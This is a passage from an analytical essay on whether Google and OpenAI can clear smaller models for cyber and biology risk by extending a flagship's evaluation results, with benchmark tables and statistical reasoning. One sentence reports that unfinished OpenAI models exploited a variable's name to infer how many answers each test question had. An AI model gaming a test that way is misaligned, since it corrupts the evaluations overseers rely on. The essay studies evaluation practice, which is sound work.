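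Google did not treat 3.5 Flash's clearance as covering 3.5 Flash Cyber, the specialist model fine-tuned from it. It restricted Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners in a pilot programme, reasoning that a tool for finding vulnerabilities helps attackers as well as defenders. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the fine-tuning because Google does not publish Flash's parameters.

Google has not published a separate assessment of 3.5 Flash Cyber. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune that the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, warned that versions tuned for coding or cybersecurity might then appear without results of their own, although tuning can change a model's behaviour markedly. The index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* had no entry for 3.5 Flash Cyber in late November 2026. Limited access makes the lack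 of an assessment less dangerous than it would be for a public model, but the model's margin in cyber remains unknown outside Google.

### How much a coding lead matters

Google's best defence of its December decision is that Flash led Pro on coding, which is not one of the dangers its framework covers. Results from OpenAI's models give this some support, since o4-mini was level with o3 on SWE-bench Verified but 18 points behind on professional capture-the-flag challenges. Flash's lead of nine software repairs would be a very weak reason to expect a dangerous lead in hacking, and it is not evidence about biology.

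The later tests also support Google's position. 3.7 Flash is far stronger than 3 Flash at programming and agentic work, but Google's full assessment still placed it below every critical capability level, so 3 Flash was almost certainly below them too. The threshold claim held in every published assessment of these Flash models.

However, programming and hacking overlap considerably, and Google's account of a later release suggests that improving either skill can improve the other. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* describes the two September 2026 models as variants of one underlying model, a general version for everyone and a cyber version for vetted defenders. Google credited the improvement in coding and reasoning partly to rigorous cybersecurity training. If so, a better coding score may be a by-product of better hacking, and the public model shares the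 underlying model that received the training.

Coding and cyber scores also rose together in Gemini 4, which Google introduced in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind reports results for two powerful models, Argon and its successor Carbon. Carbon led by 6 points on FrontierSWE 2 and 8 on Terminal-Bench, which test programming, and by 13 on ExploitGym, a cyber test. These results show that a moderate lead in coding can come with a larger one in cyber, though one pair of models cannot establish a rule.

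The December decision was therefore probably right about the risk but poorly supported. Pro had already passed the cyber alert threshold, Flash had received newer training, and its one well-publicised lead over Pro was in the skill closest to hacking. Google could have repeated the cyber tests it had used on Pro, probably at far lower cost than a CBRN study with human experts. It may have done so without reporting it, but the only justification in the card is that Flash was less capable.

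### Gemini 4's smaller model

In October, Google published a long *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control and testing by outside organisations. Carbon followed on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. Google first gave access only to selected cyber defenders while it worked on safeguards, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026).

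The smaller model is Hydrogen, which Google released on 12 November. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, presented it as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday work, and Rojas (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*, placed it in a tier below Carbon and Argon. Google's published scores don't always follow that order. They are in per cent except for Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated business:

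| Test | Hydrogen | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 (computer tasks) | 71.6 | 69.0 | 77.4 |
| OSWorld-2.1 (computer use) | 77.6 | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| Vending-Bench 2 (final balance) | $14,549 | $13,718 | $16,484 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 66.6 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (science tasks) | 51.4 | 52.9 | 64.8 |
| SWE-sweep (programming) | 13.5 | Not reported | 9.6 |
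| ExploitGym (cyber) | Not reported | 42.0 | 54.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro (cyber) | Not reported | 83.4 | 88.2 |

Only weeks after Argon's release, Hydrogen beat it on three of the five tests for which both models had scores. Google reported no cyber score for Hydrogen. On 23 November, Google's index of model cards listed Argon but not Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon, another Gemini 4 model.

Google may have tested a model without publishing a card for it, and Carbon's restricted release suggests that Google considered its cyber risk separately. For Hydrogen, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run a full assessment, as it did for 3.7 Flash, or had relied on a larger model's tests. Argon's tests would be a doubtful choice, since Hydrogen outscores Argon at operating a computer. Carbon's would be a better choice, since Carbon leads Hydrogen on five of their six shared tests. But Carbon does not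 lead on the sixth, a programming test, and Google had not published an assessment of Carbon either.

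## GPT-5.6: testing the largest model to clear the smaller ones

Google has not published how it cleared Gemini 4 Hydrogen for release. OpenAI has been more open about using a flagship's results to clear smaller models. In July 2026 it released GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for all three in the dangerous domains, but OpenAI ran the most demanding cyber test only on Sol. It applied that result to Terra and Luna, and explained why. The card doesn't say whether OpenAI distilled Terra and Luna from Sol.

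### High ratings for the smaller models

OpenAI rated all three models High in biology and cyber and below High in AI self-improvement, the same ratings it gave in a preview card in June. A model is High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and High in cyber if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It reaches the higher Critical level in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

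OpenAI called this the first High rating in any category for "smaller and faster members of a model family". That is probably right about size but not about speed, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast version in its family, High. Instant was probably fast without being small. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, a blog review of the card, describes GPT-5.5 as coming in "levels" (Pro, Thinking and Instant) and GPT-5.6 as coming in sizes. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with more computing power behind each answer. It does not say the same of Instant, but its August update describes Luna as smaller than Instant.

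OpenAI gave the models the same rating but different safeguards, because it matched each model's protections to its abilities. Sol and Terra run with new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer midway. The card does not list these classifiers for Luna. If OpenAI underestimated Luna's abilities, Luna's protections could be too weak even though its rating was correct.

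### The argument for extending Sol's result

All three models took the tests for the High level. One was a set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had seldom solved. Sol scored 96.7%, Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI found a similar spread on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that require turning known flaws into working attacks. Sol scored highest, Terra roughly matched GPT-5.5, and Luna roughly matched GPT-5.4.

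To test for Critical capability, OpenAI had Sol spend days searching for flaws in widely used, well-protected software and trying to exploit them. Sol found credible flaws and built parts of attacks, but never a complete one. The card's overview says that Terra also failed to carry out a complete attack in testing, but the account of the Critical test describes only Sol's runs. OpenAI ruled out Critical capability in Sol and extended that conclusion to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and scored lower on tests such as capture-the-flag.

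Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Sol is below the Critical level in cyber.
2. Terra and Luna are weaker than Sol on the common cyber tests.
3. A model that is weaker on those tests is no stronger at the work that defines the Critical level.
4. Therefore Terra and Luna are below the Critical level too.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The Gemini cases depended on whether a small model's lead over the flagship was smaller than the flagship's margin below the threshold. If the small model has no lead, any margin is enough, so OpenAI doesn't need to know how far Sol is below the Critical threshold. But the argument then depends on Terra and Luna being weaker than Sol in the relevant skill.

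Size adds little to the argument, because a small model can outperform the previous generation's flagship. OpenAI seems to count GPT-5.5 among its "larger models", yet Terra beat it at capture-the-flag, at debugging OpenAI's research experiments, and at speeding up the training of a small language model. The conclusion therefore has to rest on the scores, which come from models released on the same day.

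### Whether the order holds for harder attacks

Later results support the claim that Sol was below Critical. In September OpenAI tested whether several models could break through software isolation on 22 targets. Sol succeeded on one, and GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, succeeded on ten.

The evidence that Terra and Luna are weaker than Sol on the common tests is also fairly strong. With only 63 capture-the-flag challenges, Terra would have to score below about 87% for Sol's lead to exceed two standard errors. But the models ranked in the same order on ExploitGym, which is far larger, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Sol's near-perfect score may hide part of its lead, but a larger lead would only strengthen the argument.

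The doubtful step is from the common tests to the Critical level, because those tests leave out the skill that kept Sol from reaching it. A capture-the-flag challenge has a planted flaw and a definite end. OpenAI says the Critical test is meant to capture abilities that such challenges measure poorly, such as choosing promising targets and discarding misleading leads. Sol's main weakness in that test was judging which leads deserved more work. ExploitGym is closer to real attacks, but it supplies the flaw, so it doesn't test that judgement either.

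It would still be odd for Terra or Luna to judge leads better than Sol while doing worse at all the related tasks, and there is some direct evidence that they don't judge leads better. In August, OpenAI tested new versions of Sol and Luna on simulated network attacks that require a plan and several linked steps, with 16 attempts at each. Sol completed 10 of the 12 exercises for which it has a result, and Luna completed 8 of 13. Luna completed none that Sol had failed. This is more informative than comparing averages, which could hide a few exercises where the small model does better.

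Across generations, results on the same exercises match the capture-the-flag ranking less closely. GPT-5.5 completed 11 of the 12 exercises Sol was given, while Sol completed 10, and GPT-5.3 Codex beat the newer GPT-5.4 by 10 to 9. These one-exercise differences may be due to chance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also compared Sol with GPT-5.5 and found that Sol led on both short and long tasks, but by much more on the long one. Sol scored 95% on expert capture-the-flag challenges, against 85% for GPT-5.5, and completed a long simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10.

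GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are also closer comparisons for Luna and Terra than Sol is. OpenAI had already placed both models below Critical, and on ExploitGym Luna performed much like GPT-5.4 and Terra much like GPT-5.5. Together, this evidence makes the conclusion about cyber very likely true, though a short run of Terra on the Critical test would have been better evidence than any of it.

### Biology and the size of the margin

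OpenAI used three tests for the Critical level in biology. The results tables list Sol and, for comparison, earlier models, but not Terra or Luna. OpenAI still concluded that Sol, Terra and Luna did not need to be treated as Critical. Unlike in cyber, it gave no argument for extending Sol's results to the other two models.

| Purpose of the test | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
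| Predicting how well variants of a viral vector assemble (correlation) | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.600 |
| Picking out the protein that binds to a target (%) | 0.4 | 7.6 | 30 |
| Designing DNA that binds strongly (% of wins over a free tool) | 13.8 | 13.7 | 90 |

An argument based on how the models rank would be weak here, because their scores follow hardly any consistent order. GPT-5.4 scored 3.5% on the protein test, well above the newer GPT-5.5. On DNA design, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5% and Sol scored 13.7%. A developer could not use general ability or the easier biology tests to predict which of two models would do better.

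The rule-out for Terra and Luna is reasonable in both domains, but for different reasons. In cyber, it rests on their rank below Sol, and in biology, on the distance to the threshold. On proteins and DNA, every model was so far below the threshold that their order hardly matters. The viral-vector test was closer, but Terra or Luna would have had to beat Sol by 0.071 to reach the threshold, and Sol differed from GPT-5.5 by only 0.001.

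The biology result depends on how good the tests were, and OpenAI soon retired two of them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI dropped the protein test because some unfinished models had used a variable's name to work out how many correct answers each question had. It dropped the DNA test because the scores came from another model's predictions rather than laboratory results.

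### Terra's lead on laboratory knowledge

Sol outscored the other two models on three of the four biology tests for the High level. Terra scored highest on the fourth, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with 84.1% when refusals are counted as correct. If Terra's lead were real, the domain claim would be false for this skill.

With so few questions, it probably isn't. The standard error of Terra's score is

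√( 0.841 × 0.159 / 60 ) = 0.047

or about 4.7 percentage points. By the earlier formula for the difference between two scores, Terra's lead would exceed two standard errors only if Sol scored below about 69%, which means a lead of some 15 points, or nine questions. Terra's 84.1% is not a whole number of questions out of 60, so OpenAI presumably averaged over repeated runs. Repetition reduces the randomness in a model's answers but does nothing about the luck of which 60 questions are in the test.

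That formula is a little too strict for two models that answered the same questions, since only the questions on which they disagree tell them apart. If Terra alone is right on b questions and Sol alone is right on c, the lead is convincing when roughly

b − c > 2√(b + c)

If they disagreed on ten questions, Terra would have to win nine of them. For two models that both score around 84%, the number of questions needed to establish a lead of size d, without question-by-question results, is about

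n = 8 × 0.84 × 0.16 / d²

A 5-point lead would take about 430 questions, and a 3-point lead about 1,200.

Counting refusals as correct can also change which model scores higher. Suppose one model answers all 60 questions and gets 49 right, while another refuses 10 and gets 41 of the remaining 50 right. The first scores 81.7% however refusals are counted. The second scores 68.3% if refusals count as wrong and 85.0% if they count as correct. Their accuracy on the questions they answered is nearly equal, at 81.7% and 82.0%.

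The effect can be that large in practice. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on these same questions, or 90.0% with refusals counted as correct. Astra must have refused 16 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, which is 86.4%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, reports scores that leave out refused questions, as the 86.4% does. These scores are better for ranking models but still imperfect, since a model is likely to refuse the most hazardous questions, and those may be harder or easier than the rest.

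OpenAI's rule of counting every refusal as a success makes sense for its main purpose, which is testing whether a model might reach a threshold, because it gives a cautious upper limit. But it is a poor way to compare the knowledge of two related models, because it gives a higher score to the one that refuses more often. If Terra refused just two more questions than Sol, those extra refusals would count for 3.3 points.

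OpenAI noted that even Terra had scored below the older GPT-5.5, and thought that chance and the test's lack of difficulty could explain it. Later results on the same questions also suggest noise. In August, Luna beat Sol with 82.97%. In September, GPT-6 Sol beat GPT-6 Luna by 79.2% to 69.2%, although that comparison may treat refusals differently. Each of the three sizes has led in turn. Terra's lead did not affect the ratings, because OpenAI rated all three models High in biology.

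### The August update

OpenAI relied more heavily on inference when it updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT in August. The system card for the new versions, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), placed both below Critical in cyber because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions. The August Luna's rating therefore depends on its similarity to the July Luna, which was rated below Critical because it was weaker than the July Sol, the only one of these models that was given the Critical test.

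Such chains become less reliable as they get longer because small differences between versions can accumulate. Five updates of 2 points each would look minor individually but add up to 10 points. A developer can avoid this by comparing each new version with the fully tested model instead of its immediate predecessor.

In biology, OpenAI skipped the viral-vector test. Sol had already scored below the threshold on the other two Critical tests, and under a majority rule the third could not change the outcome. The logic is correct, but the skipped test was the one on which Sol had come closest to the threshold. In July, it had reached 88% of the threshold on that test, compared with 25% on proteins and 15% on DNA. A majority rule would also clear a model that crossed one threshold by a wide margin and stayed below the other two.

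OpenAI left out the AI self-improvement tests as well, because Sol's results on several general tests were similar to those of the July version. It was more cautious about the High level, rating Luna High in cyber even though Luna fell below the High mark on a test of exploiting flaws in web applications.

### GPT-6: separate cyber tests, but not always in biology

A flagship model's test results can clear the smaller models in its family only if they clear the flagship itself. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its next flagship. Astra was rated Critical in September, so its result could not clear the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released later that month.

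OpenAI therefore ran its automated cyber tests on both. It had already retired the capture-the-flag set, which had become too easy, along with the Critical test that Sol took in July. These are some of the new results, in per cent:

| Purpose of the test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws | 100 | 81.7 | 43.4 |
| Exploiting recently disclosed flaws | 31.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
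| Finding flaws in large programs | 85.4 | 66.3 | 34.2 |
| Breaking through software isolation | 45.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

OpenAI judged both smaller models to be below Critical. The three models ranked in order of size on every test, apart from one tie. This is good evidence for the step that was doubtful in July, though the gaps between the models varied enormously. GPT-6 Sol scored more than four-fifths as high as Astra on known flaws, some of which the models may have seen in training, but about a sixth as high on recent ones. A test on which models score near the maximum can rank them correctly and still be almost useless for judging how far apart they are.

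This clearly tightened the cyber testing, but it didn't fully repeat Astra's assessment. Astra was also tested in expert-led attacks on well-protected browsers and operating systems, while OpenAI reports only automated tests for the other two models.

In biology, OpenAI kept the July method for the smallest model, GPT-6 Luna. It said Luna did not have to take the Critical tests because it had scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the High level. This comparison resembles the European Code's condition for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Luna does seem to be weaker at what these tests measure. It scored below the results OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol in July by 1.7, 1.3 and 1.7 standard errors on the virology, protocol and open-ended troubleshooting tests. None of these deficits is conclusive alone, but adding them up and dividing by √3 gives a combined deficit of about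 2.7 standard errors.

Whether that predicts anything about the Critical tests is another matter. GPT-6 Sol took the new versions of them itself:

| Purpose of the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral-vector assembly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 | 0.600 |
| Protein function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 | 0.60 |
| Virus–host interaction | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 | 0.75 |
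| Viral evolution (lower is better) | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 | 9.40 |

GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than the larger Astra on two of the four tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest model, did best on the last. These leads are small and may be noise, but they don't support the idea that a model that is weaker on the High tests will also be weaker on these. As in July, the protection comes from the gap between the best models' scores and the thresholds. Clearing Luna this way will stop being safe once the best models approach the thresholds, because a small model could then cross one that the larger model had not.

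### GPT-6.2: a smaller model at the Critical level

OpenAI continued to publish separate cards for its smaller models in October. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers updated versions of those two models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two sizes. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work.

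OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both Astra and Sol. It rates both models Critical in cyber and High in biology, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement. Because both models were rated Critical in cyber, OpenAI had no cyber rule-out to extend from Astra to Sol. The different self-improvement ratings show that OpenAI did not simply copy Astra's ratings to Sol.

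GPT-6.2 Sol reached the Critical level eight weeks after OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Sol below it. If OpenAI had cleared the new Sol based on its similarity to the old one, as it did in August, it could have released a Critical model with safeguards designed for a High one.
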